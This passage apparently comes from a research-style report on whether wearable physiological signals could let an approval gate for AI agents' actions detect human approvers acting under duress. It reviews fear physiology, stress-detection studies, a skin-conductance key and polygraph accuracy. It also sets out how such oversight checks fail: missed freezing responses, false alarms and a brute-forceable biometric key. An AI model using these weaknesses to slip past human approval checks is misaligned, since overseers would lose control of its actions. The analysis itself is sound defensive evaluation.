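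Siegel and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that each person has a small set of recurring fear patterns. If so, a gate could learn the engineer's own patterns instead of relying on a universal one. But this would require recordings of her when she is afraid, and LICET records only calm sessions.

Even a perfect fear detector could not reliably identify duress, because an overseer approving the deletion of backups may be terrified of erasing the wrong ones when nobody is threatening her.

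### Why a threat can slow the heart

People who freeze in fear can have a slow pulse, so a test that relies on a racing pulse will miss them. Many animals stop moving when they notice a predator, and their hearts slow down. Humans do something similar, and their palms sweat at the same time. The parasympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system slows the heart while the sympathetic branch activates the sweat glands. A simple rule might count the sweat as evidence of fear and the slow pulse as evidence of calm, even though the same threat caused both.

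Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues (2026), in *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, tested 235 people in a video task. Participants stood on a platform that measured their sway and waited up to nine seconds for a figure to draw either a gun or a phone. If it drew a gun, they had about half a second to press a button, and with some figures a slow or wrong response led to an electric shock. While people waited under threat, they swayed less and their skin conductance rose. Whether they could predict when the figure would act made no difference. Several earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found that heart rate slowed as people waited for a threat, but at least one found that it sped up.

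Timing explains part of the disagreement. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, a study that included police recruits, participants' hearts slowed while they prepared to shoot, more so when the threat was greater, and sped up when they fired.

A sensor that averages over a minute can miss both changes. Suppose the engineer's resting pulse is 70. When the man beside her picks up his weapon, it falls to 62 for 20 seconds, and then rises to 74 for the remaining 40. Her average over the minute is exactly 70. (These numbers are invented, and other measures such as RMSSD might still change.)

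The slowing of the heart depends on more than the size of the danger. *Freeze for action*, a review, describes an experiment by Gladwin and colleagues in which participants who had a weapon in the game froze more than those who could do nothing to prevent the shock. In *Defensive freezing and its relation to approach–avoidance decision-making under threat*, people's hearts slowed before a risky decision, but the number of shocks at stake did not alter the slowing. Close attention and preparing to respond can also slow the heart when there is no threat, according to the shooting study. An approver who reads a request carefully before pressing the button might therefore show the same slowing as one who has frozen.

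The engineer's situation could well produce this mixture. *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans* associates less body sway, sweatier skin and a slower heart rate with a threat that is still at a distance but unavoidable, and one of the men is upstairs with her family. If her heart had slowed, LICET's first version would have counted her as low risk. The second version might refuse her, but it could not distinguish her from someone unusually relaxed.

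A long threat may be harder to detect than a sudden one. Bodily responses generally shrink as the same event repeats, so someone whom a blackmailer has pressured for months may respond only weakly to the next demand. Exhaustion or giving up could also weaken the response, though how much any of these effects weaken it is uncertain. The shooting tasks presented threats that lasted seconds, so they don't measure how people respond after an hour with armed men or a year of blackmail.

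### Sensitive to arousal, but not to its cause

Skin conductance follows arousal more closely than it follows whether a feeling is pleasant, according to the meta-analysis *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. A signal can be sensitive to arousal without being specific to its cause. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* is more favorable to the idea that emotions have distinct bodily patterns, but it still lists fear, anxiety and anger together as emotions that activate the sympathetic nervous system.

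The averages from Siegel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If two groups of readings are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages differ by *d* standard deviations, then

accuracy index = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. For brief skin responses, fear differs from rest by 0.61, which gives an index of 0.67. Fear differs from happiness by only 0.11, which gives 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. A detector that used this signal alone, with a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of frightened people, would also flag 59 per cent of people at rest and 77 per cent of happy ones.

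Measuring several signals and having a good baseline for each person should make it easier to tell fear from rest, because much of the variation in the signals comes from differences between people. These measures would help much less in telling fear from excitement if both change the same signals in the same direction.

The apparent accuracy of a fear detector or a wearable stress detector therefore depends heavily on the comparison group. If that group is resting in a quiet room, any good measure of arousal will appear accurate. But people who approve an AI agent's actions may have just argued with a colleague or run up a flight of stairs, and some will be nervous because they take the decision seriously. A false alarm rate measured on resting volunteers doesn't account for these people.

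## Tests of duress and stress detectors in the laboratory and in daily life

A duress detector could be useful even if fear has no bodily pattern of its own, as long as it raised the alarm for most threatened approvers and few others. In 1979 the developers of an alarm for security staff studied whether heart rate alone could do this. They used wearable tape recorders to record the heart rates of 22 Albuquerque police officers, 20 men and two women, during routine work and in life-threatening situations. They then used a computer to work out how quickly and reliably an alarm would have gone off under rules that compared heart rates on duty with a laboratory baseline. The developers concluded that a guard's normal bodily responses could probably signal abnormally high psychological stress automatically, quickly and without an attacker noticing.

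These recordings captured real danger, but officers in danger also run and fight, which raises the heart rate even without stress, and nobody was forcing them to approve anything. The closest match to the hospital engineer would be an officer forced at gunpoint to tell the dispatcher that all is well, and 22 officers are unlikely to have produced many recordings like that. This may not matter much for a guard's alarm, since an officer under extreme stress for any reason may need help, but an approval gate has to distinguish coercion from everything else that raises the heart rate.

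### A key that should fail under coercion

Gupta and Gao (2010), in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, designed a cryptographic key to resist duress. The key is a long secret number that unlocks a file or a door, and software computes it from the owner's voice and skin conductance each time the owner needs it. A frightened owner should be unable to produce the key, and they argue that attackers who know this will have no reason to threaten anyone.

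The owner enrols while calm. Software turns each ten-second skin recording into 50 bits by comparing 50 numbers with a threshold, then checks which bits are consistent across recordings. For a consistent bit, it stores a real piece of the key under the usual value and random data under the other. For an inconsistent bit, it stores real pieces under both values. To recover the key, the owner gives a new reading, and each bit selects one stored piece. If too many bits have changed, the random data makes the key unusable. If the designer sets a stricter standard for consistency, the system refuses fewer calm owners but accepts more frightened ones.

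Gupta and Gao could not threaten anyone with real violence, so they looked for substitutes. Their 43 volunteers, students aged 18 to 30, sat in a small air-conditioned office with sensors on three fingers. In the first experiment, the volunteers read phrases aloud while looking at pleasant pictures, then again while watching a horror film and hearing a fake heartbeat speed up.

In the second, harsher experiment, each volunteer typed sentences on a computer after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash it and lose all the data. The researcher left the room. Three minutes later the computer restarted and displayed error messages, whatever the volunteer had pressed. The researcher came back, examined the keyboard and accused the volunteer of negligence. Some volunteers kept apologising, and some confessed to hitting the key.

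Four of the 43 participants took off their sensors when they became nervous, which left 39 to analyse. These four may have been among the most distressed, so the analysis could be missing some of the people most relevant to detecting duress. A working gate would also need a rule for what happens when an approver's sensors stop sending data.

Gupta and Gao call it a "false positive" when a stressed person still obtains the key, so their false positives are missed cases of duress and their false negatives are false alarms. In the accusation experiment, their best setting for skin conductance detected 96.8 per cent of stressed samples and gave false alarms on 2.2 per cent of calm ones, which would be excellent for a duress detector.

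There are several reasons not to expect such figures at an approval gate. Each volunteer's calm data consisted of 18 ten-second samples, or three minutes in total, about as long as the typing lasted. Half of the samples trained the system and the other half tested it. The 2.2 per cent therefore represents about 8 refusals among some 350 calm samples, all recorded in the same few minutes as the training data, with the same electrodes in the same room. No volunteer came back on another day. Gupta and Gao also did not test people who were happy, sad or angry, and they expect more refusals of legitimate users in those states.

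The calm part also always came before the stressful part. Skin conductance can drift during a sitting, for example as sweat builds up under the electrodes, and the system would have counted any drift as stress. The 3.2 and 2.2 per cent figures come from one combination of settings, which the researchers chose from many after seeing how each had performed. Error rates were higher with the horror film, which Gupta and Gao attributed to some clips not being frightening enough.

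The complete key, which included voice, accepted stressed people more often. It missed between 6 and 15 per cent of stressed attempts at the lower thresholds and up to 22 per cent at the higher ones, and it refused at most 4.5 per cent of calm attempts. These attempts were partly artificial, because the researchers recorded no voices during the accusation experiment and instead paired its skin readings with passwords from the first experiment. No volunteer tried to unlock anything while being accused.

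Gupta and Gao's formula also shows that the 50 bits contain much less information than they seem to. Each of the 50 numbers is

φᵢ = αᵢ × s

where *s* is the average skin conductance over the ten seconds and αᵢ is a fixed random multiplier. Bit *i* is 1 if αᵢ × *s* reaches the threshold *t*, which happens when *s* reaches *t* / αᵢ. As *s* rises, the bits therefore switch from 0 to 1 in a fixed order, and at most 51 patterns can occur. Gupta and Gao estimate that an attacker who had the stored tables, and knew how stress usually changes people's bits, would still face about 40 bits of uncertainty in the worst case, or roughly a trillion possibilities. But an attacker who also read the multipliers from the device, and had a recording of the spoken password, could simply try all 51 patterns. It would not matter how frightened the owner was.

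The skin test therefore depends entirely on whether one average, the background level of skin conductance, has changed. In the fear studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, that level rose too little to be distinguishable from no change. It probably rose more here because an accusation by an angry researcher is more upsetting than most laboratory films. But being told off for breaking a computer is a poor stand-in for duress, because the students believed that they had already done something wrong and nobody was using a threat to make them do anything.

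### Mock captivity

Military survival schools come closer to duress because they include a captor who wants something. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger* describes a two-week American course in survival, evasion, resistance and escape (SERE) for personnel at high risk of capture. Trainees spend a week in the classroom and several days living outdoors, then instructors "capture" them and hold them for several days. The mock interrogations are particularly stressful.

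Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, followed soldiers through a similar exercise of about 24 hours. The soldiers faced a series of threatening scenarios and waited in a guarded cell between them. The researchers measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva, and tested the soldiers' thinking before and after. One group of 20 was already in a poor state when it started the exercise, after 48 hours of intense tasks.

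Cortisol would be of little use at an approval gate. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) notes that measuring it requires obtrusive sampling and delayed laboratory analysis, so it cannot track stress in real time.

Heart measurements from these schools are more relevant, but the available result is discouraging for a simple detector. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* summarises a 2007 study by Morgan and colleagues of 16 men on a US Navy course. A week before the captivity phase, the researchers measured each man's vagal tone, the parasympathetic branch's calming influence on the heart, which researchers usually estimate from HRV. Men with lower vagal tone later performed better in mock captivity, although stress detectors tend to treat low HRV as a sign of strain. The sample was small and the measurement came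 a week early, so we can infer little from it about the men's heart activity during interrogation. But the result suggests that a low reading can reflect the person as well as the situation.

A survival school could host a much better test of an approval gate. Instructors could order trainees wearing ordinary watches to refuse a certain authorisation, and interrogators could then pressure them to give it. The same trainees would also give the authorisation freely on a normal day, and again when tired and hungry but not under interrogation. Without that last condition, a detector could score well by detecting exhaustion rather than duress. None of these three publications describes such a test. Even in such a test, the trainees would know that the interrogators were colleagues and that the course would end.

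### A week with a Fitbit

An approver would most likely wear a consumer device on the wrist, and Google has tested one in a staged stress test and in ordinary life. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that detects stress on the Fitbit Sense 2 watch by combining heart rate, HRV, skin conductance and skin temperature.

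The researchers trained the model on data from 45 Google employees who took an online version of the Trier Social Stress Test, the standard way to induce stress in volunteers. The employees had to prepare for a mock job interview, speak for five minutes to a recorded panel of three stony-faced interviewers, and then do a surprise mental arithmetic task. They reported feeling clearly more stressed afterwards.

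To train the software, Abdel-Ghaffar and his co-authors needed to label each minute as stress or no stress. The usual method is to label the speech and the arithmetic as stress and the resting periods as calm. A model trained on these labels had an accuracy index of 0.87, but the researchers rejected it because it had mostly learned slow shifts in the signals between one part of the session and the next. Gupta and Gao's system could have the same problem, since their calm samples all came first. Abdel-Ghaffar's team instead marked by hand the minutes that looked like a burst of arousal, wherever in the session they fell. The index fell to 0.79, and it now measured how well the model matched labels that the researchers had chosen by looking at the signals themselves.

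These 45 employees had worn the watch in daily life for the previous week, and 42 others did the same without taking the staged test. Five to seven times a day, the researchers prompted participants by phone to rate how stressed they had felt from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as stress. Participants also received a daily list of moments when their skin conductance had risen, and had to attribute each one to stress, heat or exertion, humidity, or an unknown cause. The table compares the results with those of the staged test, both at the product's alarm threshold.

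| | Staged stress test | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled minutes that were stressful | 41% | about 14% |
| Sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In daily life the software missed more than half of the stressful minutes, and more than half of the minutes it flagged were not stressful. Its accuracy was still 85 per cent, mostly because stress was rare. The published figures imply that about 145 of every 1,000 labelled minutes were stressful. The software flagged 68 of those, along with 77 of the other 855, so it classified 846 minutes correctly. A watch that never detected stress would have classified 855 correctly. The rarity of stress also explains why accuracy was higher in daily life than in the staged test, although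 the software was hardly any better at telling stressful minutes from the rest.

Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, give a more extreme example. One of their models was 71 per cent accurate but detected only 8 of 196 anxious samples, or 4 per cent. Labelling every sample calm would have been 72 per cent accurate.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. A watch that never detects stress has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.5. The Fitbit software scored 0.69. But because people rarely remember to the minute when they felt stressed, the researchers marked an entire stressful period as correctly detected if the software detected stress within ten minutes of it. To find out how much this lenient rule raised the score, they moved each person's detections to random times of the day and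 repeated this 1,000 times. The random detections scored 0.63 on average, so the software was reliably better than chance, but only by 0.06.

Some of this shortfall comes from the labels, since a rating of 3 out of 5 may describe a mildly annoying meeting. An armed man in the kitchen would probably cause a much larger response, so the sensitivity of 0.47 does not estimate how often the watch would detect the engineer's captors. The false alarm rate is more informative because the calm minutes included many in which the body was active for some other reason. An older detector had triggered many of the prompts when someone's heart rate or HRV changed, and the daily lists covered rises in skin conductance. The calm minutes therefore resemble an approver's working day much more closely than a laboratory rest period does.

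Missing data would be a further problem for a gate. The watch could not measure HRV reliably in 38.9 per cent of minutes, or heart rate in 9.8 per cent, and LICET requires both for every approval. Readings would fail less often for an approver who sits still for a minute than for someone going about their day, but they might fail more often for an approver who is trembling. When a reading fails, the gate must either refuse the approval or use fewer signals. In the staged test, the index was 0.79 with all four signals and 0.68 with only skin conductance and temperature.

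The software also needs more data than LICET may provide, because it analyses changes over the current minute and the 30 minutes before it, while LICET may record for as little as 60 seconds. Even half an hour would be too short for the engineer, whose captors arrived an hour before she approved the request. The burst of arousal that the software was trained to detect might well have ended before the 31 minutes began. If she had struggled with her captors, the watch might also have classified the struggle as exercise and excluded those minutes.

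### When the setting changes

A detector trained on stress from public speaking or mental arithmetic might not detect stress caused by threats. Several recent studies have examined how well stress detectors work when the difference between training and testing conditions is much smaller.

Sahu and colleagues had 111 Indian students give a speech, take part in a group discussion and sit through an interview while sensors recorded their heart activity and skin conductance. The students rated their own anxiety after each activity. The best model trained and tested on the speech had an index of 0.82. When the researchers trained models on one activity and tested them on another, the best index for each pair was between 0.57 and 0.65. The same students did all three activities, so differences between people cannot explain the drop. It must come from differences between the activities, even though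 these are far more similar to each other than to a home invasion.

A manufacturer might try to teach a gate each approver's own fear response by recording new users as they give a stressful speech at enrolment. Sahu's results give little reason to assume that a recording of someone's stage fright would help the gate recognise their fear of a gunman, although the models pooled all the students, and a model fitted to one person might transfer better.

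The researchers got similar results with different people in a different country. They trained models on their own students' speeches and tested them on another collection of recorded speeches, then did the reverse. The best indexes averaged 0.62.

Liu and Ning tested stress detection from skin conductance alone on five public collections with 95 people in total, covering laboratory stress, memory tasks, driving and simulated office work. They scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for chance, and high only if a model does well on both stressed and calm samples. One collection, WESAD, contains recordings of 15 people who read magazines and then took the Trier test. Its creators reported 93 per cent accuracy at telling stress from other states. Liu and Ning's best conventional model scored 0.74 on people from WESAD after training on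 other people from the same collection. The same type of model scored 0.20 after training on the other four collections instead.

Real driving was harder to classify, with a score of 0.42 when the model had trained on the same collection, but the score fell only to 0.33 when the model had trained on other data. The collection with the highest scores therefore depended most on training in the same laboratory. In all of Liu and Ning's tests, a model trained on a single other collection did worse than one trained on the target collection.

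One of these transfers failed because the model's alarm threshold did not suit the new recordings. The model, trained on a memory task, had an index of 0.83 on WESAD, so it usually gave stressed samples higher scores than calm ones. But at that threshold it flagged 95 per cent of stressed samples and 97 per cent of calm ones.

A company could reduce false alarms without recording anyone under duress, by collecting a few thousand ordinary approvals and raising the threshold until only a tolerable share of them set off the alarm. But it still would not know how many threatened approvers scored below the new threshold.

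Liu and Ning also took a neural network trained on four collections and trained it a little further on labelled recordings of other people from the fifth. Its average score rose from 0.22 to 0.41, about as good as training on the fifth collection from the start. So the network had learned something general about stress and only needed adjusting to the new setting. Adjusting a detector for an approval gate in the same way would require labelled recordings of other people approving requests under threat, which nobody has.

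#### Evidence that some detectors do transfer

Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, had much better results. They took models trained on mental arithmetic in their earlier research and applied them unchanged to 35 new students, who wore four devices at once. The median index for telling arithmetic from rest was 0.97 on a Garmin sports watch, using heart data alone, and 0.96 on a chest strap. Consumer hardware is evidently good enough to detect this kind of stress, and a model does not always have to be retrained for each new device.

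The same students also heard sudden loud noises and held their hands in ice water. When these counted as stress too, the index fell to 0.75 for the watch and 0.73 for the chest strap, but a laboratory recorder that also measured skin conductance still reached 0.97. This last result is the best evidence here that a detector trained on one kind of stress can recognise others, and it suggests good skin sensors could make a large difference.

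The older model did far worse with data from a research wristband that also measured skin conductance. Its index for arithmetic was 0.72, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on the new students' own data. For half of the students, the older model's index lay between 0.40 and 0.96, so it did worse than chance for some and very well for others. The older model had been trained on data from the same type of wristband, but the researchers suspect that the quality of the wristband's recordings varies a lot from one deployment to the next.

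Each comparison was with the first ten minutes of the session, when the students were resting. The models therefore only had to distinguish each condition from rest, and the slow drift that Google's researchers worried about could have made this easier. The study does not show whether the laboratory recorder could distinguish a person who is afraid from one who is concentrating, excited or out of breath.

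*Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) reports on six healthy young adults. Using only wearable sensor data, models correctly classified more than 83 per cent of physical stress and recovery, but only about half of psychological stress, and misclassified the other half as rest. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but this kind of error matters because an approver under threat is likely to be sitting down, and the worst mistake a detector could make is to classify her fear as rest.

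*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested models on people whose data were not used in training. Average accuracy was 71 per cent on a dataset about stress and exercise, 63 per cent on one about exams and 50 per cent on one about mental effort. Accuracy varied widely from person to person, so an employer could not tell from the average whether the detector worked for the engineer who approves deletions.

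#### Would more data help?

Most of these studies had fewer than 120 participants, so a larger dataset might solve the problem. In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026) assembled about 23,000 hours of skin conductance recordings of 731 people from 29 public collections. They used about 20,000 of those hours to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model that learns the structure of a signal from unlabelled data and that others can adapt to particular tasks.

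The model performed well on two types of device absent from its training data, which supports the more optimistic half of Amin's findings. But its balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 0.7 on any task, and it scored 0.60 at telling stress from calm in new people outside the laboratory. The researchers also tried three larger general-purpose models and hand-designed features, and the best of all these methods scored 0.64. The main comparison leaves out tasks on which no method beat chance, so these figures come from the more successful experiments.

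Very different methods had similar results, which gives less reason to expect further gains from better software. Alchieri and colleagues conclude that the methods are probably near the limit of what the signal can reveal about these labels. They suggest that states such as stress may be hard to identify from skin conductance without knowing the context, which agrees with Neubauer's review.

This limit might not apply to duress, for two reasons. The labels in such datasets are noisy, so some of the apparent errors may be the participants' rather than the model's. A death threat is also a much stronger stimulus than a stressful shift at work. The stronger stimulus could make a detector more sensitive, but it would not reduce false alarms.

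### What a convincing test would need

None of these studies recorded a person approving something because of a threat. The Albuquerque officers faced real danger but no demand for approval. Gupta and Gao's students were upset only by a film and an unfair accusation. Captors at survival schools make demands, but everyone knows it is an exercise. Google's employees reported on the stress of an ordinary week. Combining the results would not fill the gap, because no one knows how people's responses to an exam or an interrogation exercise relate to the response of somebody whose family is in danger.

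A direct test would need few cases of duress, but they would have to be real. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its detector catches more than 90 per cent of threatened approvers. It would need 29 independent, documented cases in which the approver was wearing the sensors, and the alarm would have to have gone off in all of them. If the true sensitivity were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of that would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. With one miss, the manufacturer would need 46 cases.

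False alarms are far easier to study. If 3,000 independent, freely given approvals produced no alarm, the manufacturer could claim with the same confidence that its false alarm rate was below 1 in 1,000. A large organisation might collect that many in a few months of normal work, with approvers who were busy, tired, ill or excited in the usual proportions. It could safely assume that nearly all of the approvals were freely given.

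A buyer may therefore one day see a duress detector advertised with a trustworthy false alarm rate but a sensitivity measured in students doing arithmetic. Customers will also press the maker mostly to reduce false alarms, because they notice those every week. Google chose its higher alarm threshold after testing what users preferred. In the staged test, the higher threshold cut the false alarm rate from 29 to 10 per cent and sensitivity from 75 to 42 per cent. This is a sensible trade for a wellness feature. The maker of an approval gate would face the same complaints about false alarms, but would learn of missed duress only if a victim later came forward.

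## What the polygraph record shows about accuracy

No one has properly tested a detector on people under real duress, but polygraph examiners have spent more than a century trying to infer a hidden state of mind from similar signals. They record relative blood pressure with an arm cuff, skin conductance with electrodes on the hand, and breathing with bands around the chest and abdomen. Police forces, courts and intelligence agencies have acted on the results, and researchers have disputed their accuracy for at least fifty years.

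### How the two main tests work

Because bodies differ so much, examiners compare each person's responses to different questions in the same sitting, as the National Research Council explains.

The comparison question test, the most widely used polygraph format, mixes accusations with other uncomfortable questions. Suppose somebody has stolen cash from a hospital safe and the police test a porter. The examiner might ask "Did you take the money from the safe?" and then "Before you turned 18, did you ever steal from someone who trusted you?" The examiner expects the porter to answer no to both. Most people took something as children, so the examiner assumes the answer about childhood is a lie, or at least one the porter feels unsure about.

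If the porter is innocent, the childhood question should bother him at least as much as the accusation. If he took the money, the accusation should produce the larger response, because he has more to lose if the examiner catches that lie. An examiner usually asks roughly three questions of each kind, then judges the porter truthful or deceptive or calls the result inconclusive.

This test assumes that arousal indicates guilt, but an innocent person can easily react strongly too. The National Research Council gives the example of an innocent weapons scientist who reacts more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft because espionage is a more frightening accusation. Someone who has been falsely accused before may react the same way. The reviewers found no mock-crime study that had independently checked whether liars found the accusing questions more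 stimulating than the comparison questions, and whether everyone else found the comparison questions at least as stimulating as the accusing ones.

In a concealed information test, the examiner asks about details that only an involved person would know. The examiner might ask the porter whether the thief took $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. A thief who remembers taking $30 should respond most strongly to that amount, while an innocent porter has no reason to single it out. The test relies on the orienting response, a brief shift of attention towards something new or personally important, in which skin conductance rises and the heart slows. It doesn't depend on the person being afraid, or even lying.

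The format also lets an examiner calculate in advance the chance that an innocent person will fail. With five questions and five possible answers to each, someone who knows nothing has a (1/5)⁵ chance, or about 1 in 3,000, of responding most strongly to the right answer every time. Real tests don't require a perfect score to count someone as guilty, because guilty people don't always respond most strongly to the right answer.

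For *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steal exam questions from a lecturer's office while 19 others waited. A professional examiner then showed each person four sets of pictures, such as a set of faces that included the lecturer's. Each set opened with a picture that didn't count, followed by five others, one of them correct. The correct picture scored two points if it produced the largest skin response in its set and one point if it produced the second largest. Anyone who scored at least five out of eight was classed as guilty.

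If innocent people's responses are random, that rule would classify about 10 per cent of them as guilty. In the experiment, it classified 2 of 17 innocent people (12 per cent) and 15 of 17 guilty people as guilty. The researchers excluded five other people's recordings from these figures after the examiner noticed deep breathing or finger and hand movements.

### The National Research Council's 57 studies

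The National Research Council reviewed 194 studies of polygraph accuracy and found that only 57 met minimal scientific standards and gave usable data. All 57 concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes like the theft of the exam questions. The table gives their results.

| Studies | Datasets | Median accuracy index |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, all formats | 52 | 0.86 |
| Laboratory, comparison question test | 37 | 0.85 |
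| Laboratory, concealed information test | 13 | 0.88 |
| Field | 7 | 0.89 |

The difference between the two formats is small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers concluded that polygraph tests can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the person has no training in beating them.

Studies varied widely around the median of 0.86. Among laboratory studies with a false alarm rate of about 10 per cent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. The reviewers found that the studies' format, sample size, quality and funding explained little of this variation. Accuracy was no higher in newer studies than in older ones, which suggests that decades of refinement had done little to overcome the ambiguity of the signals.

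The National Research Council also thought that the published figures were too high, because polygraph experiments, like early trials of medical tests, take place under easier conditions than real use. Developers first try a new medical test on clear-cut cases, with expert staff and well-maintained equipment. It rarely does as well when doctors use it on patients who have several illnesses and take other medicines. In polygraph experiments, examiners test people straight after the mock crime, each participant knows whether they committed it, and conditions are the same for all.

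The reviewers found no convincing evidence that higher stakes improve accuracy overall. Practitioners argue that a real thief should be more frightened than a volunteer, who loses almost nothing by failing, and therefore easier to catch. But an innocent suspect also has more to fear from a real accusation, and may respond more like a thief.

Some researchers handled mistakes in a way that made their results look better. In three US Department of Defense studies, researchers told guilty volunteers to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them. An examiner who accused an innocent volunteer therefore found out immediately and could look for another explanation for the strong responses. If the examiner found one, the researchers could remove that volunteer from the study. Nobody looked for reasons to remove correct accusations, so the false alarm rate was too low.

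### Confessions as proof of guilt

Researchers know who is guilty when they assign people to steal something, but in real investigations they usually rely on a confession, from the person tested or somebody else, to establish guilt. Police are more likely to get a confession from a suspect who has just failed a polygraph test, so relying on confessions distorts the results.

The National Research Council illustrates the problem with an example of 300 guilty suspects, 200 of whom fail the test. Thirty per cent of those who fail confess, as do 10 per cent of those who pass, which gives 60 and 10 confessions respectively. A researcher who studies only these 70 confirmed cases would conclude that the test catches 86 per cent of guilty people, when it catches 67 per cent.

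In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity, *a* is the confession rate among guilty people who fail, and *b* is the rate among guilty people who pass, then

apparent sensitivity = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

With the same confession rates, a coin toss would appear to catch 75 per cent of guilty people. If nobody who passed confessed, it would appear to catch all of them.

In 1991, the psychologist William Iacono made a similar argument, using a thought experiment to show that a polygraph test no better than chance could look highly accurate in a study based on confessions. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019) objects that Iacono seems to have chosen his assumptions to produce this result. That criticism is fair for the extreme case, but some bias follows from the single assumption that failing the test makes a guilty person more likely to confess, and getting confessions is one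 of the main reasons police use polygraphs. The size of the bias in practice is unknown.

### The dispute since 2003

Critics and defenders of the polygraph disagree about what counts as proof of guilt or innocence. Critics want proof that doesn't depend on the polygraph result, from people with something real to lose. By that standard, neither laboratory nor field studies meet both requirements, because the stakes in the laboratory are trivial and the proof in the field is unreliable. Defenders accept assigned roles and confessions as imperfect evidence, and argue that the two kinds of study support each other.

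Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), both critics of the comparison question test, reviewed fifteen years of new research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They accept that the test is better than chance, but conclude that the quality of the research has changed little, that the test's error rate is still unknown, and that defenders have misrepresented the Council's findings as support for an accuracy of 90 per cent or more.

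Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) give the most thorough defence in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They combined 138 datasets, 59 of which were published too late for the Council's review. Their main measure was the correlation between a person's actual guilt and the test result, counting inconclusive results as halfway between truthful and deceptive. A perfect test would score 1 and a useless one 0. The average was 0.69, which they convert to an accuracy index of 0.91. In 11 studies around the middle of the range, examiners were right in 86 per cent of their decisions, excluding inconclusive results.

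Field studies scored 0.76 and experiments 0.64. Honts and colleagues infer that laboratory results, if anything, understate the test's accuracy on real suspects, and they report that accuracy rose steadily as people had more at stake. But the datasets with real consequences were essentially the field studies, where confessions would also inflate accuracy. Among the experiments alone, offering a reward raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.66, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit the defenders' and the critics' explanations equally well.

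Their better evidence comes from two field studies, published in 2013 and 2014, that tested people in pairs. When two people flatly contradict each other about an event, one of them is normally lying, so a researcher can estimate accuracy without a confession. If each test is right with probability *p*, and the two results are independent, then one person passes and the other fails with probability

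*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A test that is right nine times in ten would split 82 per cent of pairs in this way, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Accuracy in the two studies was about the same as in other field studies, which is some evidence that confession bias doesn't explain most of it. However, an examiner who has just failed one person may expect the other to pass, and that expectation could produce split results from a poor test. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar dispute the method, and two studies are too few to settle the matter.

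Honts and colleagues acknowledge that the field research is weak. Nearly all of it relies on confessions collected after the event, and many researchers on both sides of the debate conduct polygraph tests for a living or appear as expert witnesses. About 93 per cent of the variation between their datasets reflected real differences rather than chance, and the factors they examined explained little of it.

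*Psychology and the lie detector industry* (Iacono, 2024) traces how the field has changed since David Lykken's 1974 critique. Lykken also developed the concealed information test. In *The Polygraph*, a debate hosted by the British security research centre CREST, a speaker calls it the best polygraph test available. Honts and colleagues reply that nobody has established its accuracy in real investigations, and that it misses many guilty people in the existing field data. They estimate that even in Japan, the only country that uses it widely, police use it in about 0.6 per cent of criminal cases.

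The critics have the stronger case about polygraph accuracy in real investigations, because neither confessions nor two studies of pairs can establish a precise error rate. But both sides accept that bodily signals provide some information about guilt when an examiner asks carefully matched questions.

### From matched questions to a single reading

A polygraph index of 0.85 doesn't predict how well an approval gate would detect duress, because deception and duress are different conditions. The hospital engineer isn't lying when she approves the request. The gate could score higher than 0.85, since her fear for her family may be far stronger, and so easier to detect, than a volunteer's worry about a mock theft. It could also score lower, since she may have frozen or become exhausted.

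The gate also lacks the comparison that makes a polygraph work. A polygraph compares responses to matched questions minutes apart, with the same electrodes in the same room. LICET compares one recording with a baseline from other days. Suppose that *d* is everything unusual about the person's body that day, such as a cold or a strong coffee, and that it raises every reading equally. Let *r* and *c* be the responses to an accusing question and a comparison question, *f* the effect of fear on the gate's reading, and each *e* a random fluctuation. Then

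polygraph: (*d* + *r* + *e*₁) − (*d* + *c* + *e*₂) = *r* − *c* + *e*₁ − *e*₂

gate: *d* + *f* + *e*

The effect of the coffee cancels out of the polygraph's result but remains in the gate's. As an invented example, suppose that readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 and from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that guilt shifts the polygraph's result by 1 and fear shifts the gate's by the same amount. The polygraph would then have an accuracy index of 0.84 and the gate 0.74.

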